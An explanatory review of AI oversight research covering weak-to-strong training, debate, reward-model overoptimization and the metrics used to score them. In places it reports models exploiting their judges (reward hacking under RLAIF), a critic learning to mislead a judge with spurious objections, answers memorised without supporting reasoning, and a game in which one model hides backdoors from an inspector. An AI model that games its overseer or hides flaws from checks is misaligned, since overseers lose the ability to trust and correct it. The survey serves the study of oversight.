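# Why some oversight results improve as the supervised model grows stronger

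## What the gap is and how oversight is scored

In AI research, oversight means training a model or checking its work so that it does what its developers intend. The overseer is the person or model that does the training or checking. An overseer is called a supervisor if it supplies the labels a model trains on, and a judge if it gives verdicts on finished work. The supervised model may be better at the task than its overseer, and the capability gap is the size of that advantage. For example, when someone who cannot program asks a model for an app, the gap in programming is wide, but there may be no gap in knowing what the app is for.

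People usually expect oversight to get worse as this gap widens. Developers train many models on human feedback. People rate outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) imagined a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether that much code was safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry, and by then models were already producing vast amounts of code.

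Two findings seem to contradict the expectation. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' labels, larger students recovered a larger share of their ability on language tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, and more persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often.

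Both results come from GPT-4-generation models. How far they generalize depends on what the researchers changed between runs and what they counted as success.

### The procedures

Weak-to-strong training needs three training runs. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers (fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples). The supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. The hope is that the flawed labels work by elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new.

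In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who reads the exchange and picks an answer. Each model has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds and limited each argument to 150 words. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant called proposer-critic debate. One model offers a solution, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on the solution.

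In consultancy, a single model argues to the judge with no opponent, as when a garage tells a driver that the gearbox needs replacing and there is no second mechanic to ask. Debate is compared against consultancy, so the details of the consultancy setup affect how good debate looks. Khan and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues used a version in which the consultant defends its own solution, because forcing a model to argue for something it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak.

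In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge scores the answers of the model being trained, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Similarly, a pupil who practises essays on an automatic marking program learns to make better arguments, but also to use long words if the program rewards them. Winning approval through the judge's errors, without being right, is called judge exploitation, or reward hacking in many papers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked their judge for eight independent votes on each mathematics solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward.

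Best-of-N is a milder way to optimize for a scorer's ratings. The researcher draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one the scorer rates highest, without changing the model itself.

An Elo rating is a skill score computed from wins and losses. The everyday case is chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

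A lead of 100 rating points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. In a debate tournament, a debater wins when the judge picks its side, so its rating measures persuasiveness, and researchers can compute it without knowing any of the correct answers. Khan and colleagues had to use the answer key to check whether a high rating goes with truth.

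### What the researchers change

The simplest test of the expectation is to keep the overseer fixed and make the supervised model stronger. Burns and colleagues did this by giving the same supervisor's labels to students of increasing size, which widened the gap at each step. Weakening the overseer also widens the gap. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and cutting its replies to fewer than fifty words.

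In practice, developers may well raise both sides together, with each generation of models judging the next, and the trend can then be quite different, even in the same task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the player trying to defeat oversight, then plotted both against the model's general ability. Suppose both plots are straight lines, with slope *m* for overseers and slope *n* for their opponents. The overseer's lead then changes by *m* − *n* if both players gain one point of general ability, and by −*n* if only the opponent does.

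In the debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. If those trends held, strengthening only the debaters would not change the judge's chances, but strengthening both the debaters and the judge would improve them. In a game where one model hides a backdoor in a program and another looks for it, general ability helped the hider more than the inspector, so the inspector's odds get worse as both models grow stronger. The inspector began with the advantage, though, and even the strongest hiders won little more than half of their games against the weakest inspectors.

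Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when oversight proceeds in a chain, where each model that passes oversees a stronger one and every step must succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance was 51.7% in debate and 10.0% in the backdoor game, and it fell further for stronger systems.

Researchers can also keep the same two models and vary the amount of optimisation, meaning how strongly the process favours what the overseer approves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of this using models of the GPT-3 family. A large scorer stood in for human judgement and supplied the true score. A smaller scorer, trained on the large one's preferences, served as the fallible overseer, and best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning optimised for its score.

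To measure the push, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. With *d* as the square root of that quantity, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score climbs at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, because past that point the selection mostly picks out the small scorer's mistakes.

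Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the supervised model separately. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true score at almost the same KL divergence, and the fallible scorer overrated them by almost the same amount. The stronger model therefore did not exploit its overseer more, whereas more optimisation against the overseer eventually lowered the true score. The experiment covered only two models, both old, but it is a good reason to treat strength and optimisation separately.

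The quality of the overseer limits how much optimisation is worth doing. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%.

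Many experiments change strength and optimisation at the same time. Kenton and colleagues trained a model that was at first slightly worse than its judge at the mathematics problems but soon became better, and the same training taught it what the judge would accept. Khan and colleagues varied their debaters by using four language models and adding best-of-N and a revision procedure. The choice of underlying model mattered most, but a "more persuasive" debater might be either a better model or the same model with more selection.

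### What the researchers measure

The standard score for weak-to-strong training is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the strong ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

PGR can rise even when the student falls further short of its ceiling. In an invented example, a supervisor scores 60%, and a student trained on its labels scores 70% against a ceiling of 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points available, so PGR is 50%. A stronger student with the same supervisor scores 82% against a ceiling of 95%. It has gained 22 of the 35 points available, so PGR is 63%, but it is 13 points below its ceiling, compared with 10 for the first student.

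The shortfall equals the unrecovered share multiplied by the distance from supervisor to ceiling. In the example, the unrecovered share shrank by about a quarter while the distance grew by three quarters, so the shortfall grew. PGR can therefore rise even as the model, after weak supervision, misses more questions that it could have answered correctly.

PGR can also hide large differences in accuracy. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same student, the 2023 model Qwen-14B, on science questions under two supervisors. The student reached 77.9% with a supervisor that scored 64.7%, and 88.1% with one that scored 83.8%. The ceiling was 93.4% both times, so PGR was 46% and 45%, even though the student's accuracy differed by about ten points.

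The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. On a reading task, one training method that Lang and colleagues tried left the student below its supervisor, with a PGR of −11%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) lists a mathematics student at 21.2% against a ceiling of 19.6%, which gives a PGR of 120%. Scores above 100% are possible because the strong ceiling comes from one way of training on correct labels, and other training can beat it.

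A PGR measured on one set of models and data also may not hold for others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 for methods that Claude agents discovered on two small models, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. When one of the agents' best methods was tried on a production-scale model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

Some papers measure the performance gap from a different baseline. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training recovered 45% of the gap, using the peak accuracy of ordinary RLAIF, 72.6%, as the baseline. Debate training peaked at 74.7%, and training with an automatic answer checker peaked at 77.3%. The judge's own score on such problems was 66.7%. With that score as the baseline, as in the weak-to-strong formula, debate training recovered about 76% of the gap and ordinary RLAIF about 56%. The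 45% figure is therefore not directly comparable to a PGR from weak-to-strong training.

Debate experiments usually report judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the correct answer. This number can rise when the debaters get stronger, even if the judging doesn't improve. One of the debaters in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues could solve 74% of a set of programming problems on its own. A judge that approved every solution from such a model would be right 74% of the time, and it would be right more often with a better model. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every question one right and one wrong answer, with a debater for each, so that guessing yields 50% however strong the debaters are. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, an average that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. Kenton and colleagues used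 the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth.

The trained model's accuracy is distinct from both PGR and judge accuracy. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained their debaters, so their figures measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts before any model had learned from them. During training, the measures can move in different directions. Under ordinary RLAIF, Kenton and colleagues saw the reward go up while the judge's verdicts and the model's answers both got worse. They contrast their debate results with concurrent work by Wells and others, in which the trained model solved more problems even as its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A trend in PGR, judge accuracy or the trained model's accuracy therefore needs its own evidence.

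The favourable trends have three possible explanations. Stronger models may know more about the task, so that weak supervision has more to draw out. They may argue in ways that are easier for a weaker judge to check. Or the favourable experiments may have contained nothing that tried hard to exploit the overseer.

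## Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Weak-to-strong training is a good way to test whether stronger models hold more knowledge for weak supervision to draw out, because the overseer contributes only labels. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, announced the founding experiment in December 2023. As the student grew, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose on language questions, fell on chess puzzles and stayed low on human preferences.

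### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. All shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest was GPT-4 itself. Their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. For example, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to judge as correct or incorrect. The supervisor learned from one half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct.

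In the chess task, the models had to write the best first move of a puzzle from the website Lichess. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the students began with some knowledge of chess.

The preference task used conversations in which people had compared several possible replies from an assistant. The student had to predict which reply the person preferred. Developers call such a model a reward model and use its scores as the reward when training an assistant on human feedback. The preference task is therefore the closest of the three to ordinary practice, although Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it.

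The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every combination of models. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one. PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students.

On chess puzzles, performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% for some narrow gaps between supervisor and student, but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Some students trained on very weak supervisors' labels solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

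On preferences, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even for fairly narrow gaps.

On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor as well as the size of the student. A larger supervisor narrows the capability gap and a larger student widens it, so the wider gap doesn't explain why PGR rose with student size. Something else about larger students raised PGR, and its effect outweighed the harm from the wider gap on the language tasks but not on chess.

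A side experiment on image recognition gave results more like those for chess. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were two DINO models, which learn from images without labels. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, though two students are too few to establish a trend.

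### What the repairs suggest

Burns and colleagues then looked for ways to raise PGR and found a different method for each task. No method worked on every task, and the pattern of successes gives some evidence about why each trend rose or fell.

On language tasks they added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answer when it disagrees with the label. In effect, it changes what the student trains towards:

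training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student rates it more likely correct than not. In ordinary training the target would be 0.3. With α, the weight on the student's own prediction, set to 0.75 and that prediction rounded to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training favors the student's judgment over the supervisor's. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

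With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, so PGR rose more steeply with student size when the confidence loss was used.

The confidence loss gives the student almost no new information about the correct answers. The only new information comes from the rounding, which the researchers set so that half of each batch came out as yes, matching the balanced datasets. This balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, though it mattered in a few, so most of the improvement must have come from elicitation. Small students probably did worse because their own answers were wrong more often.

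Two further tests support this reading. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the models with five correctly answered examples instead of fine-tuning them. Small models did badly, but the largest often did about as well as they did after fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations, using correct labels. It scored 72% on the original models and 78% on models that had first been trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. Training the models on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from their activations.

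However, a student with a high ceiling may still have unreliable answers of its own. When Lang and colleagues had GPT-2 supervise Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ordinary training gave a PGR of 4%, and the confidence loss pushed the student below its supervisor. With the better Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the same loss raised PGR from 18% to 33%. The student could reach 90% with correct labels, so it was able to learn the task, but it apparently did not already have answers that poor labels could elicit.

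Burns and colleagues improved the chess results with bootstrapping, which replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels puzzles for a still larger one. With two intermediate models before the final student, PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with size where it had previously levelled off.

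The first supervisor and the final student were the same as in ordinary training, so the large students already had the chess ability, and the labels had failed to bring it out because the gap between supervisor and student was too large. Each round used 50,000 new puzzles, though, which may account for some of the gain.

A related experiment may explain why the jump matters. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than without fine-tuning. If a weak supervisor's labels are reliable mainly on easy puzzles, training on those labels would have the same limit.

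Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preference tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so dividing the gap into smaller steps could do little to improve it.

Unsupervised fine-tuning helped on preferences. Before the student was given any weak labels, it was trained to predict the text of the same conversations, including both good and bad replies, with the human ratings removed. This raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training.

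The suggested explanation is that base models do not readily represent which reply a person would prefer, and that training on conversations makes this more salient to them. If so, the low PGR on preferences was at least partly a failure to elicit what the student already knew. The evidence is weaker than for the language tasks because some replies came from people or stronger models, and the student may have learned something new from them.

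The repair also recovered only 30–40% of the gap (PGR), even when the researchers combined it with stopping training at the best point, which they could identify only by checking the correct answers. They listed the difference between the language and preference results as an open question.

### Replications on open models

The original models were private, so other researchers have repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of them. On the other four, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to measure.

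The confidence loss did less well. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI pointed out that the loss had also made little difference for models of about this size in the original experiment.

This replication confirms that weak-to-strong training works on ordinary language tasks. Because it used only one pair of models, it cannot show whether PGR rises as the student grows. Many later experiments have the same limitation. In those that did vary student size, the result depended on the training method.

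*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used a small GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones. When training ran for longer than usual, the accuracy of the largest student, GPT-2-XL, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. A larger student can therefore do worse than its weak supervisor if it trains long enough to fit the supervisor's labels.

This matters for the original comparison because Burns and colleagues trained longer on some tasks than on others. On language tasks, the students went through the data twice, and training stopped early once they no longer improved at matching held-out weak labels. On chess, they went through it five times with no early stopping. These differences in training may explain some of the difference between the rising and falling trends. They are unlikely to explain the preference result, where students went through the data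 only once and perfectly timed stopping added only about five points of PGR.

Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on the amount of data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models to match the predictions of a smaller model on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The larger student did better than its teacher only when the data was limited. With enough data, it matched the teacher, including its errors.

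More recently, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller models to teach larger ones of various sizes during pretraining, with 50 billion tokens for each. The larger models improved at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text and at standard tests. But on text like their training data, the benefit shrank as the student grew, and every smaller teacher made the 8-billion-parameter student worse. The trend can therefore depend on the test, even for the same students.

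Label quality also affects the results. *EnsemW2S* (2025) repeated the size sweep with Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, and combined several weak supervisors instead of using one. Combining them improved results across the range, except where the models were too small to learn the task.

Learning preferences from a weak model's labels was still difficult in 2026. Wen and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B supervise Qwen3-4B, a much newer model, on chat preferences and on checking mathematics and code. Most of the established methods they tuned by hand reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

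*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over from one set of preferences to another. The researchers used 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models to supervise 8-billion-parameter students from the same families. They trained each student on one preference dataset, then tested it on others about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

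Many of the gains shrank or disappeared on other datasets. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset and a slightly negative net gain on a different one. A PGR that large can arise only when the supervisor and the ceiling have almost the same score, because PGR divides by the difference between them. The gain in points is more informative in such cases.

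Le and colleagues had more success when they penalised the student if its internal representations drifted far from those of the pretrained model. For students trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, this raised the gain over the supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The result fits the idea that weak labels can damage useful knowledge as well as draw it out. The method did not always work, and one Qwen student still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

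### Separating knowledge from size

Larger models usually know more, so comparing models of different sizes cannot show whether knowledge or size produces the trend. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) separated the two using hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, from the open Pythia and OLMo families. Within one pretraining run, the student's knowledge grows while its size stays the same.

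Only students from later checkpoints beat their supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp rather than gradual. Students also did better when their activations encoded concepts linearly, which agrees with the classifier results of Burns and colleagues. These results are the most direct evidence that knowledge from pretraining makes weak-to-strong training possible.

Yao and colleagues also proved a result about a simplified neural network, which shows how pretraining and the supervisor's errors could interact. Let *d* be the distance between the student's current parameters and the correct ones. Near the correct solution, the pull that training on weak labels exerts towards it is at least

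μ × d² − φ × d

where μ describes how steeply the true error rises away from the solution, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can push training off course. The expression is positive as long as *d* is greater than φ/μ. A student that starts further away than that moves towards the correct solution, and the guarantee runs out once it gets that close.

The guarantee holds only within a region around the solution, and pretraining has to bring the student into that region. From a random starting point, the simplified network makes almost no progress even with correct labels. In this account, whether the student can improve on its supervisor depends on what it already knows, and the supervisor's errors limit how much it improves. Real language models are much more complicated, but the same two factors would explain why students often beat their supervisors and still fall short of their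 ceilings.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar dependence on knowledge in reinforcement learning. Some of its weak supervision consisted of training on as few as eight problems, rather than on a weaker model's labels. Qwen models learned to solve new problems in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had prepared them for, but failed on graph problems. Llama models failed in all three areas. Their reward on mathematics rose quickly, but they had memorised many of the correct answers, which their written reasoning did not support.

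The methods that Claude agents discovered for Wen and colleagues had the same dependence. One relied heavily on the predictions the student made before any training. It worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

Another method treated each weak label as an unreliable measurement and corrected it using the strong model's own preferences. It brought no clear gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues traced this to the base model's initial preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that the model had the knowledge but that they had not found the right way to elicit it, since they only had it choose between two replies with a single token and no reasoning beforehand.

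## Why a stronger student copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes

A student that matched its supervisor's labels perfectly would make all the same mistakes, and its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns and so might be expected to copy more. They measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. When the supervisor was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did. Agreement fell with student size on language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences.

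The elicitation explanation fits this result. If a large student already represents the right answers well, the weak labels mainly show it which task to do, and a limited number of wrong labels will not override what it knows. On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain over its supervisor is easy to count:

extra correct answers = supervisor's mistakes corrected − new mistakes made

Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A small student corrects 60 of the 300 mistakes and makes 35 new ones, so it scores 725. A larger student corrects 120 and makes 21 new ones, so it scores 799, although it still repeats 180 of the supervisor's mistakes.

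Real students repeated many of their supervisor's mistakes too. In ordinary training, their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor only 70% of the time, so higher agreement means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

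Large students also pick up more mistakes as training goes on. On the preference task, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, but usually kept rising when the gap was narrow. On language tasks with a wide gap, stopping at the best point, instead of the point chosen using the weak labels, added about 15 points of PGR in ordinary training and about 5 with the confidence loss.

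### Mistakes that are hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues suspected that the result depends on how easily the student can imitate the supervisor's errors, and they tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of one mid-sized model. The supervisor classifier could use only some of the activations. The student classifier could use all of those and more, so it could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right.

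The researchers then kept the label accuracy the same but made the errors random by flipping correct labels. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and cancel out with enough examples. When the researchers added random flips to a real supervisor's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

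A related experiment on language tasks kept the number of wrong labels fixed but varied which examples had them. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students.

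Small models' mistakes seem fairly hard for large models to imitate, at least with limited data. Human mistakes are unlikely to be random, so how well these results carry over to human supervisors depends on how easy human errors are to learn.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it disagrees with it. Their result covers numerical predictions, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let T be the true values, W the supervisor's predictions and S the trained student's predictions, and let d(A, B) be the average squared difference between A and B. Then

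d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. If the student reproduces the labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- The student has a fixed set of possible prediction rules and ends up with the one closest to the supervisor's predictions.
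- The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the final linear layer of a network.
- The set contains the true rule.

To derive the bound, write T − W as (T − S) + (S − W). Squaring and averaging gives

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2 × average of (T − S)(S − W)

The bound follows as long as the last term is not negative. Because the set is convex and contains both S and T, it also contains every point S + t(T − S) with *t* between 0 and 1. Moving from S to such a point changes the squared distance from W by

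2t × average of (T − S)(S − W) + t² × d(S, T)

S is the closest rule to W, so this change cannot be negative. Dividing the change by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero leaves only twice the average product, so that product cannot be negative either. Geometrically, W, S and T form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at S.

In simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also tried the bound on molecular data, using it to choose among students trained by eight different supervisors. The student they picked, which had the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit, was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07, above the simple bound's maximum of 0.90. Real students see limited data and may be unable to represent the true rule exactly, so a fuller version of the bound adds terms for both problems.

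The assumption that the student can represent the truth is essential. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the same supervisor and student face two possible truths, with a misfit of 1 in both cases. Under one truth, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's (8.25 versus 11.25). Under the other, it is higher (4.25 versus 3.25), because the part of the labels that the student dropped was correct. Without correct answers to check against, no one could tell which case they were in.

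The misfit bound assumes that the student can represent the right answers, so it cannot establish that a student has useful knowledge. It shows why a student that can represent them would do better by failing to fit some of its labels. The bound also does not directly cover the experiments of Burns and colleagues, who mostly fine-tuned whole models on yes-or-no questions.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

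A model's representation is the set of features it computes from its input. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), a student inherits only the errors that the main features of its own representation can express.

In their example, the right answer is a number *y* that varies around zero with a variance of 1. The student has a feature equal to *y*. The supervisor has only a feature that mixes *y* with unrelated noise *z*, and 60% of that feature's variance comes from *y*. The supervisor's best prediction is then about

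0.6y + 0.49z

The supervisor's average squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², or about 0.40. The student has no main feature that corresponds to *z*, so on new examples it predicts about 0.6*y*, with an average squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. It doesn't reproduce the supervisor's noise, but its answers are still too small, as the supervisor's are.

The student in this example also has many random features, which let it match the supervisor's labels almost perfectly during training, including the noise. Those features are useless on new examples, so the noise does no harm there. A student can therefore fit wrong labels closely in training without making the same kind of mistake on new examples.

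Xue and colleagues used the models' activations to estimate how much the student can express that the supervisor cannot. The estimate required no correct answers and correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments that included 52 language models. In each experiment, they kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor, so the results do not test whether larger students inherit fewer errors.

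In general, there is no guarantee that they do. For a student that can use any linear combination of a fixed set of features, Li and Cai showed that

gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express − the student's error when trained on correct labels

Adding features can reduce the student's own error, but it can also let the student copy more of the supervisor's error. A larger student gains more only if its extra features help it do the task more than they help it imitate the supervisor. In the SciQ experiment, the student had all of the supervisor's features and gained almost nothing.

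A larger model may not have better features. When Charikar and colleagues sharply cut the pretraining data in a simulation, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one. The eight-layer network then did worse than its small supervisor.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains error correction in classification tasks through similarities between examples. Suppose the supervisor gives a film review the wrong label but gives three paraphrases of it the right one. A student that gives all four the same label must contradict either one of the supervisor's labels or three, so it fits them better by classifying the review correctly. For the same reason, a student can correctly classify examples that the supervisor never labelled, as long as they resemble correctly labelled ones.

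One test of this used a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could learn to look only for those two words. The student in the test instead used SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences.

| True sentiment | Supervisor's error on reviews it labelled | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
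|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected many mistakes on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones. The researchers had estimated how often wrongly labelled reviews had correctly labelled paraphrases, which was much more common for negative reviews. From these estimates, their theory gave error limits of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so it guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews.

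Size can also help without any pretraining. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied networks whose first layer is random and never changes, so that training affects only the final layer. The supervisor has few units and the student has many. Because the supervisor has too few units, its predictions include errors spread across many faint patterns in the data. The student learns strong patterns faster than faint ones:

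share of a pattern learned by time t = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the strength of the pattern. By time 5, the student has learned 99% of a pattern with strength 1 but only 5% of one with strength 0.01. If the right answer depends on strong patterns, stopping at this point keeps most of the answer and leaves out most of the errors. By time 1,000 the student has learned both, and its advantage is gone.

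This may be part of what happens in language models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors even without early stopping, but they trained the students on limited data for only a few passes, which could have had a similar effect to early stopping.

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. On a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1,

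student's error ≥ ¾ × (supervisor's error)²

The student's error could be as low as 0.0075 when the supervisor's error is 0.1, but it must be at least 0.61 when the supervisor's error is 0.9, however large the student is. Using a chain of students lowers this minimum error only to a quarter of the square of the first supervisor's error.

The limit applies even if the student has excellent pretrained features, provided that its final layer starts from zero. It does not apply to a student whose pretrained weights already give good answers at the start of training. Similarly, a Chinese speaker who learns colleagues' Chinese names from someone who does not speak the language may end up pronouncing them far better than the teacher. Fine-tuned language models also start from pretrained weights, so they can exceed the limit if pretraining has prepared them for the task.

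A student can't improve on every supervisor in this way. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studied linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes their predictions more cautious. A student trained with the same type of penalty can never outperform a supervisor whose penalty is already at or above the best level. If the supervisor's penalty is too low, though, a well-chosen penalty on the student can remove some of the noise.

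Moniri and Hassani also analysed a task with an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A pretrained student can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keep its existing knowledge of the hard part. The student then learns something new from the labels, which also elicit what it already knows.

### Knowledge the supervisor adds

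Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this kind of teaching in real language models. They first needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

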